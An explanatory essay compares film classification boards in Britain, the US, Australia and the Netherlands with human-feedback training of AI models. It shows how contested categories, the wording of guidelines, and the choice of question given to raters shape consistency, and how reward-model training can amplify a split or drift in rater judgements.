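# What film classification boards show about scaling human judgement of contested categories

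## How film classification works, and why AI training meets the same problem

Film classification boards sort films into categories, usually by the age of the audience, so that viewers and parents know roughly what a film contains before they see it. In some countries the state runs the board, in others the film industry does, and in some they share the work. Boards have classified films for more than a century, and the public argues about nearly all of their categories, such as "too violent for a twelve-year-old" or "too coarse for a family audience".

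Companies that develop AI pay people to judge whether a model's answers are harmful, disrespectful or unhelpful, and train the model on those judgements. Like the boards, they need many people to apply one standard thousands of times to questions on which the public disagrees.

### One film, several ratings

*The King's Speech* (2010) is a historical drama about the future King George VI and the therapist who treats his stammer. In two short scenes, he repeats the f-word several times after the therapist encourages him to swear. The film contains little else that would concern a classification board.

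Quebec gave *The King's Speech* (2010) a general visa, open to all ages, with no warning. Its classification board, the Direction du classement des films, noted a few lapses of language but said they were handled with a good deal of humour and helped to make the character human. Australian Classification lists the DVD as M, an advisory category for mature audiences, because of coarse language. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) first gave the film a 15, which shuts out everyone younger, but lowered it to 12A after the distributor appealed. A 12A admits children under twelve if an adult comes with them. The US board gave the film an R, so nobody under 17 could go in without a parent or guardian. It gave the same rating that autumn to *Saw 3D*, a film of torture and mutilation.

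Some of this spread comes from the categories themselves. A ten-year-old could see an R-rated film in America with a parent but could not see a 15 in Britain even with one, so the first British rating was stricter on that point. But differences between rating scales cannot explain why one office saw nothing to warn about and another put the film among those with hard adult content.

The boards agreed about what was on the screen. The BBFC described two isolated outbursts, not aggressive and not directed at anyone. In the written guidelines that its staff apply, it allowed only infrequent strong language at 12A, but it also warned against readings so literal that the result would confound the audience. The US board had the same scenes but a rule that more than one f-word meant an R. Joan Graves, who then headed that board, said of the rule in the Los Angeles Times article *To the MPAA ratings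 board, ‘The King’s Speech’ is just as bad* (2010) that "it would look arbitrary, if we threw it out for just one film".

Both positions are defensible, and critics attacked both. The director, Tom Hooper, said that no swear word had ever haunted him the way scenes of torture had, and yet the US board had passed films with torture scenes at PG-13. Graves answered that parents in the Midwest and the South still minded bad language a great deal, while those on the coasts worried more about violence. Spiked's *Kings can swear, factoryhands can’t* (2010) objected to the British leniency, arguing that everything a board frowns on appears in some context, so an appeal to context can excuse whatever the board happens to like.

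"Suitable for a twelve-year-old" is a contested category, meaning that informed people dispute its boundary at least partly because their values differ. Many categories are not contested in this way. For example, the US board counts a film as a feature if it runs longer than 30 minutes, so timing the film settles any dispute. Many disputes involve both facts and values. Research into whether screen violence harms children could narrow the argument over violent films, but it would not settle a disagreement between a parent in Ohio and a parent in Montreal about how much swearing should matter.

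### Four systems

The film industry set up the **British Board of Film Classification** (BBFC) in 1912, when local councils had begun to censor films by widely varying standards. It is a private, not-for-profit body funded by the fees it charges for classifying. The examiners who classify the films are now called compliance officers. According to the BBFC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they are full-time staff with months of in-house training; two of them usually watch a cinema film, and doubtful cases go to senior colleagues. The ratings are U, PG, 12A (12 on disc), 15, 18 and R18, the last for explicit pornography. Councils still hold legal power over cinemas and can overrule the board, but they have generally accepted its decisions since the mid-1920s. With some exemptions, the Video Recordings Act 1984 makes it illegal to supply a disc that the board has not classified. Streaming services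 use the ratings voluntarily. In 2025 the BBFC classified 1,315 cinema features, the most in its history, and gave 45% of them a 15 and 4% an 18.

**The US ratings board.** The Classification and Rating Administration is a division of the Motion Picture Association, the big studios' trade body, which founded it with the cinema owners in 1968. Producers and distributors fund it through fees based on a film's production cost and the submitting company's income. The examiners are parents with no other tie to the entertainment industry. The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) require them to have a child between five and fifteen when they join, and limit their service to seven years. Deseret News (2025) reported that eight to thirteen examiners serve at any time, most of them anonymously. They rate films G, PG, PG-13, R or NC-17 by predicting which rating most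 American parents would choose. No law requires a rating, but the association's members must submit their cinema films. Other producers can choose whether to submit theirs. Most cinemas enforce the restrictive R and NC-17 ratings as house policy.

**The Australian Classification Board** is a state body that began in 1917 as the Commonwealth Film Censorship Board and has worked under its present statute since 1995. When appointing members, the government must by law consider how broadly they represent the Australian community. Applicants' fees are meant to cover most of the board's costs. According to its *Annual Reports 2024–25* (2025), fees brought in A$1.34 million in 2024–25, 42% less than the year before, mainly because companies now classify much of their own material. The G, PG and M categories are advisory, MA15+ and R18+ carry legal age limits, and X18+ is for pornography. The board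 can also refuse classification, which amounts to a ban. Films must be classified before release, and the guidelines published by the Australian Government (2012) explain that the national board makes the decisions, which the states and territories enforce.

**Kijkwijzer** (roughly "viewing guide"), the Dutch system, relies on trained coders rather than a central panel to classify films. The audiovisual industry (broadcasters, distributors, cinemas and video shops) founded an institute called NICAM in 1999 to run the system, which entered the Media Act in 2001. Member companies' contributions and a state subsidy fund NICAM. It trains and tests the coders, who are mostly employees of the companies whose films they classify. They fill in a questionnaire, and the answers determine the rating. Viewers see an age (all ages, 6, 9, 12, 14, 16 or 18) and small symbols for content such as violence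 or fear. The ages limit when a broadcaster may show a programme, and cinemas must turn children away from films in the top categories. A public regulator, the Commissariaat voor de Media, oversees NICAM's own checks. Mulder, van Mil and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluatie NICAM*, called the arrangement "conditioned self-regulation". They also found it cheap, with the average classification costing NICAM €139 in 2015 and €91 in 2018, while the number of classifications grew by more than half.

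Trained professionals, ordinary parents, public appointees and the industry's own employees have all classified films. An AI developer has much the same options when choosing raters.

### From censorship to classification

All of these systems grew out of censorship or an attempt to escape it. A censor decides whether the public may see a film and what must be cut first. Early in the twentieth century, American states and cities ran their own censor boards, which had little in common. The MPAA's *G Is for Golden* (2018), the trade association's history of its ratings, recounts that Pennsylvania's board objected to any mention of pregnancy because thousands of children in the audience believed that storks brought babies. Chicago left the work to its police. In 1915 the Supreme Court strengthened the boards' legal position by ruling that films were a business and were not protected as free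 speech.

Hollywood responded by censoring itself. The studios' association adopted the Production Code in 1930 and strengthened enforcement in 1934, when a film released without a certificate began to risk a $25,000 fine. The Code was largely a list of things that no film could show to anyone, from "lustful" kissing to jokes about toilets. The Supreme Court extended free speech to films in 1952, and by the end of that decade some of the most popular films were flouting the Code. In 1966 the association's new head, Jack Valenti, negotiated over whether *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?* could keep the word "screw", and the parties settled on "hump the hostess". Two years later he replaced the Code with four ratings.

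Unlike censors, classifiers take it as given that adults may watch a film, and they consider who else should watch it and what viewers would want to know beforehand. The Netherlands stopped censoring films for adults in 1977. Britain's board changed the word "Censors" in its name to "Classification" in the 1980s, and Australia's board moved from censorship to classification with the 1995 statute. The information provided about films has since become much more detailed. The BBFC's entry for *The Hunger Games: Sunrise on the Reaping*, from November 2026, goes through the film issue by issue, down to which mild swear words the characters use.

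The break was less complete than those dates suggest. Billheimer, in *The Rise of the Rating System* (2019), points out that the first men in charge of the American ratings were the censors who had enforced the Code. Producers kept consulting them about cuts because, by the estimates of the time, an X rating would reduce a film's audience by half and an R by a fifth. The practice has continued. For almost a hundred years, the BBFC has advised distributors on how to get the rating they want. In the United States, the distributor of *The King's Speech* submitted a second version with some of the swearing edited out and got a PG-13, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Weinsteins trim a few F-words and get a PG-13 for King's Speech* reported with some disgust.

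Once money depends on a rating, people change the film to suit the standard, even where the standard is crude or arbitrary. AI training deliberately changes a model to suit a standard in the same way.

### How human feedback trains a model

A language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. This gives it a wide range of abilities but no particular tendency to be helpful, polite or careful. Developers add much of that tendency afterwards through human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and developers use those judgements to train it towards the outputs rated better.

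In the standard version, the model produces two answers to the same request. A rater, the counterpart of the film examiner, reads both and marks the better one under the developer's guidelines. After many thousands of such comparisons the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It takes in a request and an answer and gives out a number. The usual formula ties the numbers to the choices like this:

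probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores mean that raters split evenly. If 60% of raters prefer A, the scores differ by about 0.4. The developer then has the original model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much.

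Developers also give some of the judging to an AI grader, a model that applies written criteria to outputs. Its verdicts can serve as training data for a reward model or as the reward itself. A grader does not get bored and costs far less per verdict than a person. But where the criteria use a word like "excessive", the grader has to interpret it, and it will apply that interpretation to every output, whether or not the people who wrote the criteria would agree.

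An uneven standard does more damage here than on a film board, because training amplifies it. Take the 60–40 split again, and suppose the model was at first equally likely to give either answer. In the textbook form of the method, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e raised to the score gap divided by the strength of the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, a plausible setting, the odds go from 1 to about 58, so the model gives answer A about 98% of the time, even though two raters in five preferred B. Real training usually stops short of that optimum, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

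The raters' standard can also change while the developer is collecting data. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the blunter of two answers in spring, but only 40% do by autumn, after some change of staff or mood. The developer pools equal numbers of judgements from each season. The reward model is trained without dates, so it learns the average preference, 60%. By the same arithmetic as before, the finished model gives the blunter answer 98% of the time, although most of the current raters prefer the less blunt one.

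A film board that is inconsistent in this way misjudges some films, one at a time and in public. The distributor of *The King's Speech* knew the film's rating, thought it was wrong and got it changed before most people had bought a ticket. A reward model's scores come without reasons, and nobody outside the company sees them. They also govern answers to requests that no rater looked at. When the standard behind the scores turns out to be wrong, the developer has to work out which judgements were wrong, collect better ones and train again. Until then, the model keeps applying the old standard in every conversation.

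## Deciding which question the judges must answer

The boards that rated *The King's Speech* had set their examiners different questions, so their labels aren't equivalent, though a parent could easily think a Dutch 12, a British 12A and an American PG-13 mean the same thing. Dutch examiners judge whether a film could harm younger children, while American examiners predict what other parents would think of it. An examiner could believe a film is harmless and still expect most parents to object to it.

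### Harm, opinion and acceptability

Dutch coders assess whether a film could harm children below a given age. In its explanation for parents, Kijkwijzer, the Dutch classification system, distinguishes this from whether the film is suitable for those children. A serious documentary can get the all-ages label because nothing in it would harm a small child, even though the child could not follow it. Kijkwijzer leaves suitability to parents, on the grounds that their preferences and standards are too diverse for a single verdict.

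The US board, the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), took on the job the Dutch turned down. According to the Motion Picture Association's rules, the ratings exist to help parents decide whether a film is suitable for their children, and the examiners judge films by what most parents would think.

Australia's 1995 statute requires its board to consider the standards of morality, decency and propriety "generally accepted by reasonable adults". The BBFC considers both harm and whether the public would broadly accept the film for a given age group. Public acceptance matters most for content like swearing, where harm is hard to demonstrate but many people object.

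To judge harm, the examiner has to estimate how seeing the film would affect a child, compared with the same child not seeing it. The examiner cannot observe that effect by watching the film. Kijkwijzer's later factsheet lists three ways in which violence may harm children: it can make them more aggressive, dull their response to violence, or frighten them. The academics who designed the system could draw on research for the violence and fear criteria, but admitted that they relied on educated guesses for sex. Researchers cannot ethically show explicit films to eight-year-olds to measure the effects.

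The designers also called the judgement of harm subjective, and better research would not make it entirely objective. If a study found that a film gives one seven-year-old in twenty a week of bad dreams, someone would still have to decide whether bad dreams are harm or an ordinary part of childhood, and whether one in twenty is too many. NICAM also words its labels as warnings of *possible* harm. Unless a board states how likely and how serious the harm must be, hardly any finding could prove such a warning wrong.

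The Dutch rely heavily on other kinds of evidence. Mulder and colleagues report that NICAM's scientific committee declared the questionnaire valid, and that 94% of parents found the age recommendations reliable. NICAM and its regulator also monitor complaints. If complaints rise by more than 20% in a year, and growth in the number of classifications does not explain the rise, they take it as a sign that the questionnaire may no longer measure what it should. But complaints and satisfaction are opinions, and parents could fail to notice that a film harms children or be outraged by one that harms no one.

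A prediction of parental opinion is easier to test. One could show a film to a representative sample of parents who do not know its rating, ask each to choose one, and compare their choices with the board's. The headline figures from the industry's surveys are less direct evidence. In the Motion Picture Association's *91% of American Parents Find Film Ratings Help Make Better Movie Choices* (2023), 84% of parents believed the ratings were accurate. The association's *MPA Film Ratings Maintain High Trust Among Vast Majority of American Parents* (2026) again put the share who find them helpful at 91%. But a parent can find ratings helpful on the whole and still think that a particular film deserved a different one. CARA's *American Parents Views on Movie Ratings 2025* (2026) describes research that made no assumptions about the existing system. That is a better starting point, but testing one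 film's rating requires asking parents about that film.

Even a perfect survey might not settle a film's rating, because there may be no rating that most parents would choose. Suppose 35% would choose PG, 25% PG-13 and 40% R. R is the most common choice, but 60% of parents think it too strict. PG-13 is the least common choice, but it is the only rating that fewer than half of parents think too strict and fewer than half think too lenient. The board has to decide whether following "most parents" means choosing R or PG-13 in such a case.

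The Australian wording is harder to interpret. "Generally accepted" suggests that a survey could settle the question, but "reasonable" lets the board discount some respondents. If 55% of adults objected to a scene, the board could reply that many of them were being unreasonable. This discretion helps the board withstand a moral panic, but also makes it very hard to prove the board wrong.

None of these systems officially asks examiners for their personal opinion of a film, but an examiner with no study or poll to consult can easily slip into giving one. A board can catch an opinion that is insincere or that changes from week to week, but it has nothing else to check the opinion against.

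### The same films in seven countries

If the question matters, boards that ask different questions should rate some films differently. Gledoskop's *International comparison* (2016), from the Slovenian version of Kijkwijzer, lists ratings for 12 films released in 2014. These are four of them, with the columns read in the order of its list of countries:

| Film | Netherlands | Germany | Britain | France | Austria | Denmark | Sweden |
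|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sex Tape* | 12 | 12 | 15 | All | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| *The Expendables 3* | 12 | 16 | 12A | All | 16 | 11 | 15 |
| *Edge of Tomorrow* | 16 | 12 | 12A | All | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| *Lucy* | 16 | 12 | 15 | All | 14 | 15 | 15 |

Differences between rating scales explain some of the spread, as they did with *The King's Speech*. Kijkwijzer at that time had no category between 12 and 16, so a film slightly too strong for a 12 was rated 16. Some countries are also more lenient in general, and France let all ages into nine of the 12 films. But neither factor can reverse the order of two films. Britain put the comedy *Sex Tape* in a higher age category than the action film *The Expendables 3*. Germany, Austria, Denmark and Sweden did the opposite, while the Netherlands and France put both films in the same category.

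Every year, NICAM compares the Dutch ratings of 48 films with those from Germany, Britain, Austria, Denmark and Sweden. According to Mulder and colleagues, it re-examines any Dutch rating that stands out. In the years they studied, NICAM changed none of these ratings and concluded that the Dutch ratings largely matched the foreign ones. Its agreement with the regulator calls for a comparison with countries that also rate for possible harm, not suitability. Yet Mulder and colleagues concede in a footnote that the foreign boards also consider context, suitability and suggestion, and sometimes have different norms for sex and violence. NICAM can therefore attribute any mismatch to different criteria, so the comparison is unlikely to reveal many errors.

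Comparisons between countries also cannot isolate the effect of the question. The Netherlands rated *Edge of Tomorrow*, a science-fiction war film, above *The Expendables 3*. Germany, Austria and Sweden did the reverse, although all four countries officially rate for harm. Their examiners may have different values, or different ideas about what frightens a child. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites research in eight countries on what people consider harmful online. Views of sexually explicit language varied strongly between countries, but people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful. Isolating the effect of the question requires asking similar people different questions about the same items.

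### Judging a feature and judging a violation

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind for *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023). They recruited 3,373 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and made up four rules like those that schools, landlords and websites enforce. The dress code barred outfits that showed a lot of skin, had text or pictures, or included short shorts or a short skirt. The school-meal rule barred meals with a lot of sugar, a lot of fried food, or less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables. The apartment rule barred dogs that were large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. The online forum rule barred comments that were obscene, threatening, or negative about characteristics such as race or religion. Any one of the forbidden features was enough to break a rule.

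For each rule, the researchers gathered 2,000 photographs or comments. Twenty people looked at each item and ticked which of the three features it had, without knowing of any rule. The researchers then applied the rule to each person's answers, counting a violation if that person had ticked at least one feature. Twenty other people read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and marked the features that justified their answer.

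In all four settings, people who judged the rule directly found fewer violations than the feature labels implied, even though the rule is defined entirely by those features. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothing and comments. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals where at least a fifth of the feature labels disagreed, it was significant for 63%.

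Gaps of that size can reverse a decision. Suppose 60% of people tick a forbidden feature for a meal, but only 45% say the meal breaks the rule. A school that follows the majority would ban the meal if it counted the ticks, but serve it if it counted the verdicts.

Careless box-ticking cannot fully explain the gap. A person who ticks boxes carelessly has three chances to create a violation, compared with one when answering a single yes-or-no question, but the people judging the rule were also less likely to report the features themselves, for 11 of the 12 features. The gap also remained when the researchers told a further group of feature-spotters what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes could be worn in an office or school, so a lack of context does not explain it either. It made no significant difference whether people gave the verdict before or after the reasons, or whether the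 question was about breaking the rule or complying with it.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. A wrong answer about the dress code could get someone into trouble, while a wrong answer about whether a skirt is short only misdescribes the skirt. The experiment did not test this interpretation directly. If it is right, this leniency may not carry over to film classification, because an examiner who pictures a frightened child could well give the child the benefit of the doubt and rate the film more strictly.

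The researchers then trained models on both sets of labels and tested them against the verdicts of people who had judged whether the rule was broken. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and reported more false violations. On average, they lost about as much accuracy as they would from corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For comments, using a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%, and switching from feature labels to rule labels improved it by 5.5%, though the results in that setting were noisy.

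Part of this follows from which answers the models were tested against, since a model trained on one set of answers will usually do worse when tested on another. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether people should settle the facts first or start from a verdict, and a school that wanted its dress code applied to the letter might prefer the ticks. The sizes of the effects are also specific to the set-up. The researchers picked items that could arguably have a forbidden feature, which probably produced more borderline cases than a school or forum would meet, and their models were tiny by current standards. A more capable model would still have the problem, because it would learn the answers to the wrong question more faithfully.

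Kijkwijzer also derives its ratings from answers about content. If NICAM knows that the ratings are too strict, it can raise the threshold for a higher age. AI developers face the same choice. They can ask raters whether a response contains medical advice or whether it breaks a rule against dangerous medical advice, but they should not expect to infer the answers to one question from the answers to the other.

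### Raters' own views and a set policy

A developer also has to decide whose standard the raters should use. Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive labelling, which asks raters for their own beliefs, from prescriptive labelling, which asks them to apply one belief that somebody else has written down. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" to mean labelling the features of an item.) A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a social media company enforcing its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

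The choice of question changes what a disagreement means. If two raters were asked for their own views and differ, both may have answered correctly, and the developer has learned something about the range of opinion. If they were asked to apply a policy, either one of them has misread it or the policy is unclear, and the developer has something to fix. A developer who never chose between the two questions cannot tell which has happened. Röttger and colleagues argue that most datasets of this kind were built without making that choice, so their labels neither record the diversity of opinion nor apply any one standard consistently.

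They illustrated the difference with 60 raters, randomly divided into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question about criteria but had only a short definition of hate speech.

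Raters who gave their personal feelings agreed 74% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement because most posts got the same label from most people. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure that runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.20. The group with detailed guidelines agreed 94% of the time and had a kappa of 0.78. The control group's kappa was 0.15, no better than the personal-feelings group's, and these two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about.

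High agreement does not show that the guidelines define hate speech well. Twenty people can consistently apply a bad definition, and Röttger and colleagues warn that whoever chooses the belief to write down may disregard minorities. Their experiment was also small, with one set of posts and one set of guidelines. Still, the control group had a definition and an official-sounding question, and its raters seem to have fallen back on their own opinions. This suggests that asking about "the criteria" is not enough to make raters apply them.

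Balagopalan and colleagues object that even the group with full guidelines assessed only a subjective fact, whether a post is hate speech, and never judged whether it violated a policy. The distinction is small, since "meets the criteria for hate speech" is already close to a verdict. But those raters had no reason to think that anything would happen to the post's author, which could matter if people give the benefit of the doubt when someone stands to lose by their answer.

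A developer who does want to know what the public thinks needs far more raters than most projects use. Röttger and colleagues say this takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, all from the population in question, and mention one project that collected the views of 641 people on just 15 examples. A developer who gives a few contractors a two-line definition of "harmful" may believe they are enforcing a policy when they have only collected those contractors' opinions.

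## Writing guidelines that many people can apply

In the hate-speech experiment, detailed guidelines produced far more agreement than a short definition. But the kind of detail matters. Film boards have tried lists of forbidden subjects, unwritten custom and published criteria for each category, and have had problems with all three.

### Lists of forbidden subjects

According to The Bioscope's *What the censor saw* (2012), the British board started with two rules: films could not show nudity or the living figure of Christ. For everything else, the examiners followed their own sense of what would offend or upset an audience. In their first year they examined 7,488 films this way and rejected 22 outright.

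In 1916 the board's president, T. P. O'Connor, had to explain its policy to an inquiry into cinema-going. He listed 43 grounds for cutting a film, all based on cuts the examiners had made in the previous few years. The BBFC reproduces the full list. Some grounds only name a subject, such as executions, "nude figures" and "relations of capital and labour". Others depend on a word of degree or taste, such as "drunken scenes carried to excess", "indecorous dancing" and "unnecessary exhibition of under-clothing".

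Examiners can easily agree on how to apply a guideline that only names a subject, because two of them will rarely differ over whether a film contains, say, an execution. But such a guideline treats a history film about Charles I the same as a film that shows a hanging for the audience's enjoyment. Adding "to excess" or "unnecessary" lets examiners treat the two films differently, but it also requires judgements they may disagree on, such as how much under-clothing is necessary.

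The list was also a record of past cuts, so it gave less help with new kinds of film. Several grounds belong to the First World War, including scenes that might inform the enemy or disparage Britain's allies. The board cut the scene in *Frankenstein* (1931) in which the monster drowns a small girl, but London and Manchester still barred children from the film, presumably because the whole film worried them and no single cut could fix that. In 1932 the board agreed on a new advisory category, H for horror. O'Connor's grounds could not have helped an examiner choose between categories, since they covered only what to remove.

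CARA (2010) describes Hollywood's Production Code of 1930 as a long, detailed list of rules that banned childbirth, criticism of religion and "suggestive" dancing. Married couples could appear in bed, but each actor typically had to keep one foot on the floor. Examiners could easily check this rule, but it was only a proxy for sexual suggestion, and a capable director could follow it and still make the scene as suggestive as before. The Code also required films to present "correct standards of life", which examiners couldn't apply until somebody decided which standards were correct.

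### Unwritten custom

The British board had no equivalent of the Code, and its policy developed case by case. After the Second World War its secretary, Arthur Watkins, and its president, Sir Sidney Harris, reduced the policy to three questions: whether the film was likely to impair the public's moral standards, whether it was likely to offend "reasonably minded cinema audiences", and what effect it would have on children. These questions mix harm with offence, and they give no guidance on a film that would offend adults but do children no harm.

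Watkins seems to have liked the looseness. In *BBFC learning from the past*, Brett quotes his parody of Kipling's "If", in which the ideal censor can "rule, and not make rules your master". Such custom can work well in a small office. Brett writes that in the early years four examiners watched around 120 films a week, with films running side by side. Four people who share a screening room can settle what "excess" means by arguing about it, and they will remember the argument when they see the next drunken scene. An AI developer's research team is in the same position while its members label the first few hundred outputs themselves. Custom becomes a problem when the team hires three hundred contractors who took no part in those discussions.

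Custom is also hard to inspect or pass on. The board kept its early examiners' identities secret, and enemy action in the Second World War destroyed most of the oldest film files, so the reasons for many early decisions are probably lost. The Independent reported that the board still had a reputation for secrecy under James Ferman, its director from 1975 to 1998. A distributor who thought a rating was wrong could complain, but had no clear published criterion to cite.

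The change came at the end of Ferman's time. The annual report for 1998 included a codified set of guidelines as an appendix (Goldberg, 1999, *British Board Of Film Classification Publishes its Annual Report*). A new draft, intended to be clearer and simpler, followed in October 1999 (Verhulst, 1999, *New Guidelines for the Classification of Films and Videos*). The BBFC itself dates its published guidelines from 2000, when it had been classifying films for more than 85 years.

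### *Viva Maria* in Dallas

A written standard does not help much if its words could mean almost anything. In 1965 Dallas set up a board of nine unpaid citizens to decide which films were "not suitable for young persons", meaning anyone under 16. The city's ordinance covered, among other things, films that portrayed "sexual promiscuity" in a way likely to encourage it. A film met that test if the board thought it would probably give young people the impression that such conduct was "profitable, desirable, acceptable, respectable, praiseworthy or commonly accepted".

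The board applied this test to *Viva Maria*, an adventure comedy, as described in the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1968). Five members watched the film, eight voted that it was not suitable, and the board gave no reasons. Two members, a clergyman and a lawyer, later testified in court. They objected to scenes that went against "acceptable and approved behavior", but conceded that the promiscuity was implicit and depended on the viewer's imagination. They also acknowledged that sacrilege, which the ordinance did not mention, might have influenced the decision. The trial judge ruled for the city because "two or three features" of the film looked unsuitable to him. When the parties asked him for findings, he declined, saying he had too much other work.

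The cinema company and the distributor took the case to the Supreme Court, which struck down the ordinance by eight votes to one, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. Dallas*. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the majority that "sexual promiscuity" could cover any sexual contact outside marriage, depending on the reader's morals. Quoting an earlier case, he said that such wording gave the censor "a roving commission". The vagueness was not excused by the fact that the board only classified films, or that it wanted to protect children. Judges could not fix the problem by reviewing each decision afresh, because they would be applying the same vague words. Marshall also worried that film-makers who could not tell what the law meant might make only innocuous films.

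The dissenting justice on the U.S. Supreme Court thought the majority was essentially objecting to two ambiguities, which were not enough to strike the ordinance down. Dallas had already tried to fix one of them in 1966 by defining promiscuity as "indiscriminate sexual intimacies beyond the customary limits of candor in the community". The Court did not rule on that amendment, but it seems unlikely to have helped, because someone who is unsure what counts as promiscuous probably doesn't know the customary limits of candour either.

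The ruling rests on the constitutional protection of free speech from government, so neither Hollywood's private ratings board nor an AI developer has to meet its standard of precision. The testimony concerns only one film, but it is still useful because it shows examiners filling the gaps in a vague text with their own ideas of decency, and perhaps with an objection that was not in the text.

### How a modern guideline works

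The BBFC now bases all its decisions on published criteria. Its guide, *Our Classification Guidelines*, describes what is acceptable at each rating for content issues such as violence, drugs and language. General considerations such as context and tone apply to every issue at every rating, and they matter most when a film falls on the border between two ratings.

The thresholds often depend on both how much of something there is and how it is presented. BBFC's *Our new classification guidelines are here* (2024) says that, under the guidelines that took effect in May 2024, a trailer at 12A may include "isolated" strong language if it is not "aggravated". A trailer in which a man swears once at a flat tyre would probably pass, but one in which he screams the same word into someone's face might not. The BBFC also publishes short guides to particular issues, with case studies of films. Examples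 like these help where definitions cannot, because an examiner can ask whether a new scene is stronger or weaker than one the board has already judged.

Australia organises its criteria around a single idea, impact. Under the Australian Government's *Guidelines for the Classification of Films 2012* (2012), every category except X18+ and outright refusal has an impact test, followed by limits on six "classifiable elements": themes, violence, sex, language, drug use and nudity. These are the tests for the main categories, with the limits for two of the elements:

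| Category | Highest impact | Violence | Coarse language |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Very mild | Low sense of threat or menace | Very mild and infrequent |
| PG | Mild | Mild and infrequent | Mild and infrequent |
| M | Moderate | Moderate, if the context justifies it | Allowed, but aggressive or strong language only infrequently |
| MA15+ | Strong | Allowed if the context justifies it | Strong language allowed, but aggressive or very strong language only infrequently |
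| R18+ | High | Allowed | Virtually no restrictions |

The board refuses to classify a film with very high impact. The guidelines also list what can raise a scene's impact, including close-ups, slow motion, special effects, repetition and realism. A spoken reference usually has less impact than a picture, and an incidental glimpse may have less than a direct view. Examiners must also consider the purpose and tone of a sequence, and the cumulative effect of its elements.

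This list is useful for comparing two scenes. If a director adds a slow-motion close-up of the wound to a two-second stabbing in a dim corridor, every Australian examiner should agree that the impact has increased. But they could still disagree about whether it has risen from moderate to strong or only within the moderate range, because the guidelines give the direction of the change but not its size. Their answer decides whether the film gets an advisory M or a legally restricted MA15+.

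Some of the individual limits do not help examiners choose between categories either. Nudity "should be justified by context" in every category from G to MA15+, so an examiner choosing between PG and MA15+ for a nude scene must rely almost entirely on the words "mild" and "strong". The guidelines' list of defined terms does not include "impact", "mild", "moderate" or "strong", so these words take their usual meaning in the Macquarie Dictionary.

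The guidelines also contain some firm rules. Sexual violence cannot appear in a G or PG film, and for sex at R18+ the general rule is "simulation, yes – the real thing, no". Examiners who disagree completely about what is tasteful should still be able to apply both rules the same way.

### Ambiguous wording and bias

The Australian Government's review, *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2025), also criticises the Australian wording as ambiguous and warns that it can lead to "broad interpretation and potential bias in classification decisions". The government commissioned the review from the Social Research Centre, which worked with Mettlesome to hold public workshops, consult more than 35 expert groups and survey 1,020 adults and children.

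The review reports, for example, that sex scenes involving anyone other than one man and one woman are "often automatically considered higher impact". The 2012 guidelines contain no instruction to treat such scenes more strictly, so if examiners do, they must be reading it into the idea of impact. An examiner who finds a scene between two men uncomfortable could sincerely report that it had a strong impact, and nothing in the definition would show that he was wrong.

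That account is plausible, but the review does not measure the effect. It does not compare the ratings of similar films or test how examiners rate the same scene with different couples. It also reports an industry concern that decisions depend on who happens to be on the board, but adds "whether factual or not". A fair test would use pairs of scenes that differ only in the sex of the participants. Until someone runs one, the review is better evidence of what people suspect than of how often the effect occurs.

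Clear wording can be biased too. The review objects that examiners judge fetishes by a moral standard when they should be asking about harm, but the strictness here is in the text itself, which excludes bondage, spanking and candle wax from the X18+ category even between consenting adults. Examiners will have little trouble applying that ban consistently, along with any prejudice it reflects. Because the wording is clear, though, critics can point to the line they want to remove, whereas with the sex scenes they first have to show that a pattern exists.

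### Counting swear words

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule, like a speed limit, ties a result to a fact that is easy to check. A standard, like "drive with reasonable care", states what matters, and someone has to work out what it requires in each case. Most modern film criteria are standards, but the American limit on swearing is a rule.

Under the Motion Picture Association's current rules, a film that uses one of the "harsher sexually-derived words" once, as an expletive, needs at least a PG-13. A film that uses such words more than once, or even once in a sexual context, needs an R. The rules also allow violence in PG-13 films, but generally not violence that is both realistic and either extreme or persistent. Raters can count expletives, but they could reasonably disagree about whether a film's violence fits that description.

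The rule has advantages. Examiners who don't mind swearing should reach the same result as examiners who hate it, and a famous director gets the same treatment as an unknown one. The exact threshold may be arbitrary, but everyone knows it, so producers can predict the result from the script.

But the count leaves out most of what people care about. It treats a king swearing in a speech exercise for his stammer the same as a film full of abuse. Writers can also work up to the limit and use their one permitted expletive where it will have the most effect. And the rule can conflict with the board's own purpose, which is to predict what parents would choose. If most parents would accept a particular film with two f-words at PG-13, a strict count gives it the wrong rating.

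The board therefore lets raters give such a film a PG-13 if they believe most American parents would think it right, given how and where the characters use the words or how little the words stand out. This exception takes a special vote with a two-thirds majority. Ordinary ratings need only a simple majority, according to the Motion Picture Association.

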